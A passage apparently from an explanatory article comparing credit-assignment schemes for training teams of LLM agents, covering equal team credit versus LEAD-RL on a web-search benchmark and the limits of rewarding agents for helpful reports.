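| Bad report, team fails | None | −1 | −0.45 | −1 |

Zarov and colleagues conclude that giving every agent the same credit is enough to train useful teams, but they didn't compare it with any other division, so another may work better. Wu's team compared LEAD-RL with the same training under equal team credit, using a benchmark of difficult web searches. LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate, and its longest chain of dependent steps was 24.5% shorter.

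LEAD-RL counts a report as "helpful" if it contains accurate and relevant evidence, so the label doesn't measure whether one agent raised another's return. Giving credit for reports could even discourage subagents from helping each other. In a team like Avalon-M1's, a specialist that spent an hour repairing another agent's code might have little to put in its own report, and a judge that read only the report would miss the repair. This can't happen in Wu and colleagues' system, where subagents work separately, but it would matter if researchers applied the same method to teams whose members can talk to each other.
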